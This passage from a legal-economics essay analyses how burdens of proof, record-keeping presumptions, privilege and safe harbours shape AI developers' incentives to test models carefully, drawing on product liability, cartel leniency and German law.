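In their model, the side with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence supports its case, since otherwise it would be paying to lose. The other side never presents any, because good evidence would be unnecessary and bad evidence would hurt it. If the woman bears the burden, she pays for evidence only when the testing was careless. If the Developer bears it, the Developer pays only when the testing was careful. To minimise the expected cost, the court should put the burden on her if

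chance of carelessness × her cost < chance of care × the Developer's cost.

Suppose nine in ten developers test carefully, and the Developer could prove how it tested for €20,000 by having an engineer sort its logs. Putting the burden on the Developer then costs 0.9 × €20,000 = €18,000 on average. If the woman could prove carelessness for €30,000, putting the burden on her would cost only 0.1 × €30,000 = €3,000 on average, so she should bear it. If she needed €200,000 for discovery and experts, the average would be €20,000, and the Developer should bear it. Evidence that raises the probability of carelessness, as the outsiders' 54% may, strengthens the case for putting the burden on the Developer.

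Hay and Spier count discovery as part of the claimant's cost, because she may have to search many files that contain nothing useful. A claimant searching millions of tokens of transcripts could face the same problem. Hay and Spier also use their model to explain res ipsa loquitur, where carelessness is likely and the defendant often has better access to the evidence.

The model assumes that both sides can get the evidence, know what it contains and find it worth presenting, and that the court sees either all of it or none. Under these assumptions, a careless company loses and a careful one wins, whoever bears the burden. The burden therefore does not affect how careful companies are, provided the law demands only precautions that are worth their cost.

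The assumption that both sides can get the evidence can fail in an elicitation dispute. If nobody tested the January 2027 model properly and no copy survives, neither side can prove the model's score, however much it spends. The burden of proof may then decide the issue, and a company can foresee this when it chooses whether to test.

Economists also disagree about who should bear the burden when the aim is to influence behaviour. Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) concludes that if a dispute concerns one party's earlier conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive. On that view, the woman should have to prove that the Developer tested badly. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the ordinary preponderance standard can give companies the right incentives even when the parties distort imperfect evidence. The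 standard can also produce bad outcomes, and in those cases it helps to tell courts who bears the burden. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* adds that a rule that deters more harm may also discourage useful activity.

### What it costs to test and not to test

Suppose thorough testing costs €2 million. The company faces a 10% chance of a lawsuit with €50 million at stake, perhaps because many victims sue together. They win 10% of the time against a company with no records and 20% of the time against one with good records, which give them something to use. The company's expected cost is

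cost of testing + chance of a lawsuit × chance of losing it × damages.

Without testing, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × €50m = €0.5m. With testing, it is €2m + 0.1 × 0.2 × €50m = €3m, so not testing is cheaper.

Suppose a presumption against companies without records raises the claimants' chance of winning from 10% to 70%. A company with good records can still use them in its defence, so its chance of losing stays at 20%. Not testing now costs €3.5m, while testing still costs €3m.

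The result reverses again if good records are more damaging than this. If they give claimants a 40% chance, testing costs €4m.

| | Company does not test | Company tests thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| No presumption | €0.5m | €3m |
| Presumption against missing records | €3.5m | €3m |
| Same presumption, but good records give claimants a 40% chance | €3.5m | €4m |

With these figures, testing is cheaper only if it lowers the claimants' chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points.

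In the invented case, the missing attempts were so cheap that the price of the test hardly matters. Even if testing were free, the company in the example would still pay €1m with records and €0.5m without them, unless a presumption applied.

The example leaves out other reasons to test. A good test may lead to safeguards that make a lawsuit less likely, and a regulator may fine a company that does not test. Without a presumption, not testing saves the company €2.5m, but an extra 1% chance of a €250m fine would cancel that saving.

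### Presumptions that apply to missing records

A presumption encourages companies to test and keep records only if it also applies to companies that never made the records. The Directive's presumption for non-disclosure probably does not apply to them, and neither do American sanctions for destroyed evidence, so a company may be safer if it makes no records.

German medical law comes closer to the rule in the example. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, if a doctor fails to record an important, medically necessary measure, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. A doctor therefore gains nothing by leaving the file blank. A similar rule for AI could list what a developer must record, such as attempts, harness versions and abandoned runs, and require courts to presume that an unrecorded test never took place.

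That would hardly help the woman, since the Developer may admit that it made only one attempt. She needs a presumption about the missing result, namely that a proper test would have put the model above 40%.

Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 rewards good records more directly. A court presumes that a plant caused the damage if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances, unless the operator proves that it ran the plant properly. A developer under such a rule would want full logs to prove that it had tested properly. But a person injured by a dangerous model that had passed a good test would have to prove causation without the presumption.

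The existence of these rules does not establish that German doctors keep better files, or that plants pollute less, because of them.

### What happened under earlier rules

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018) covered 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, when the directive gave claimants no right to disclosure and no presumptions. Injured people won about 60% of them. Of the rejected claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove the causal link. If those shares apply to all the losing claims, about one in five of the 798 claims failed for one of these reasons.

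The count is incomplete. French databases, for example, left out first-instance decisions, and most settlements are confidential. The count also excludes people who never sued because they expected to lose, so it may understate how much the burden of proof mattered. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) later listed the burden of proof among the old directive's shortcomings.

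The evaluation identified only one claim about lost data without other material damage. A Bulgarian claimant sought about €800 for information lost from a faulty external hard disk, but could not prove that the disk had contained it. The new presumptions would not have helped, because a claimant must still prove the damage.

The EU's 2014 directive on competition damages, the one in *PACCAR*, introduced both disclosure rules and a presumption that cartels cause harm. The number of cartel damages cases with a first judgment rose from about 50 at the start of 2014 to 239 in 2019, according to a study cited in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on the implementation of Directive 2014/104/EU* (2020). But the Commission considered the evidence too limited for a meaningful evaluation. Twenty-one member states implemented the directive late, its substantive rules did not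 apply retroactively, and a first judgment typically comes about 13 years after the purchase. Most of the 239 cases were therefore probably decided without the new presumption, although publicity about the directive may have encouraged victims to sue.

The cartel presumption also left open the most expensive question, the amount of harm. *A 5% Overcharge as Minimum Damages for Antitrust Violations*, a Wolters Kluwer article sympathetic to claimants, explains that the presumption covers only the existence of harm. In one truck cartel case, a Norwegian court heard 18 economists over 34 days, and none of their models gave a reliable answer. Several European courts now assume that a cartel raised prices by at least 5% once the claimant has established some harm. In an elicitation dispute, a presumption of defect could similarly move the costly argument to whether better safeguards would have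 stopped the criminal.

### Evidence from companies that report themselves

Cartel law also offers a parallel to the company that creates evidence against itself. Under a leniency programme, the first company to report its own cartel can avoid a fine, but its customers may still sue it. Linklaters' *Leniency is back* reports that applications to the European Commission fell by 60% between 2015 and 2021, and mentions the growth of damages claims as a common explanation. Osborne Clarke notes that Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, found too little evidence to establish a causal link.

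Evidence from France is equally mixed. For its *3ème étude relative au programme de clémence* (2026), the Autorité de la concurrence surveyed more than 140 specialist lawyers and received 69 replies. Nearly 93% of respondents said the risk of damages could deter a company from reporting itself. Yet leniency applications in France had risen by an average of 45% a year since 2020. The survey measured lawyers' opinions, and about half of those asked did not reply.

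An experiment can better isolate the effect of damages. In *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, Brisset and Peterlé (2025) had 118 students play a pricing game in pairs. The players could chat, which counted as forming a cartel, and could then report the cartel. Cartel members reported in 30% of their decisions when only fines were possible, 11% when they also had to share damages, and 18% when a separate fund paid the reporting player's damages. Simple comparisons between groups found no significant differences, but regressions on individual decisions did find a fall in reporting when players shared damages.

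Cartels also became more common when players shared damages, rising from 26.5% to 48% of the rounds the pairs played. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that players trusted each other more because reporting had become less attractive. The game did not involve safety testing, and students playing for about €25 are a poor substitute for a company's board. Still, the result supports the concern that liability can discourage people from revealing a problem they know about.

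### Objections to shifting the burden

A defendant that bears the burden must spend money even to defeat a bad claim. Hay and Spier note that it will therefore pay something to settle, and that a claimant who knows this may sue whatever the merits. In the earlier example, the Developer would rationally pay almost €20,000 to avoid having to prove it had tested carefully. A companion article by Hay extends the model to cover the decision to sue, settlement and uncertainty about the merits. A presumption that applies only after the claimant has proved something specific, such as a gap in records the law required, is less open to this kind of abuse.

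Companies might also produce paperwork instead of better tests. A developer could log ten attempts per task with a plain harness, satisfy a checklist and miss capabilities that a better harness would have revealed. A court could reject such records as inadequate, but it would then need experts to argue about elicitation, which would make the case more expensive.

A presumption may raise small developers' costs without changing their behaviour. Suppose a small company faces the same €2m testing cost and €50m in damages, but only a 1% chance of a lawsuit. The presumption raises its expected cost of not testing from €0.05m to €0.35m. Testing would still have an expected cost of €2.1m, so the company continues not to test and safety does not improve. The problem is much smaller for tests that cost a few thousand euros.

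Insurance could add to the expense. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank, reports the European Commission's rough estimate that product liability reform would raise companies' liability premiums by 25% on average. The estimate also includes the effects of covering software and more kinds of damage, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the burden of proof.

Staff may also stop writing down their doubts if a claimant can later read them. In the French survey, a few lawyers praised oral leniency statements because they leave no trace inside the company. If the Developer's engineers discussed abandoned runs only by phone, the woman would have less evidence and their colleagues would have less to learn from.

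### Privilege for self-critical analysis

Some American courts have tried to protect frank internal discussion with a privilege for self-critical analysis, which keeps an organisation's review of its own conduct out of discovery. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused to order the hospital to disclose the minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed a patient's death. The judge reasoned that staff would speak less openly if a claimant could use the minutes against them.

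The Developer probably could not claim the privilege for its pre-release test. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court held that any such privilege would not cover routine safety reviews before an accident, partly because companies already have good reasons to conduct them. The privilege would be more likely to cover a review conducted after the break-in to find out what went wrong. California's state courts do not recognise the privilege, because only the legislature can create privileges there.

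Privilege alone would not make testing financially worthwhile in the example either. If it reduced the claimants' chance of winning against a company with good records from 20% to 10%, testing would cost €2.5m, still far more than the €0.5m for not testing. Privilege would also deprive the woman of the records she needs.

A narrower privilege could protect employees' opinions but leave scores, transcripts and settings open to disclosure. Congress drew a similar line for hospitals in 2005, protecting certain patient safety reports but not the original medical records. French law also bars judges from ordering disclosure of the self-incriminating statement a company makes when it seeks leniency, according to LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026).

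### Safe harbours for good testing

A safe harbour limits liability for a company that meets set conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one in which a company can receive reduced penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it. This safe harbour excludes some serious or bad-faith cases.

Protection from fines would still leave the company open to damages claims, and leniency for cartel members has the same problem. Britain's competition authority has proposed giving the first company to report a cartel full immunity from private damages as well. The European Commission opposes this, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026). In France, a company with full immunity from fines is already exempt from damages claims, but only those by victims who did not buy from it, directly or indirectly, and who can get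 compensation from other cartel members. LexBlog reports that 67% of respondents to a French survey favoured broader immunity.

Immunity from damages would be harder to justify in the invented case. A cartel has several members who can pay, but under immunity the woman could recover only from the criminal, who may have no money. She would need something like the fund in Brisset and Peterlé's experiment.

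A more modest safe harbour would remove only the presumption. If a developer used current published methods, kept full logs and acted promptly on the results, the claimant would bear the ordinary burden of proof. In the example, the claimants' chance of winning would stay at 20% instead of rising to 70%, which is enough to make testing worthwhile, and the woman could still sue. A developer that measured 54% and kept full logs but released the model without stronger safeguards would not qualify.
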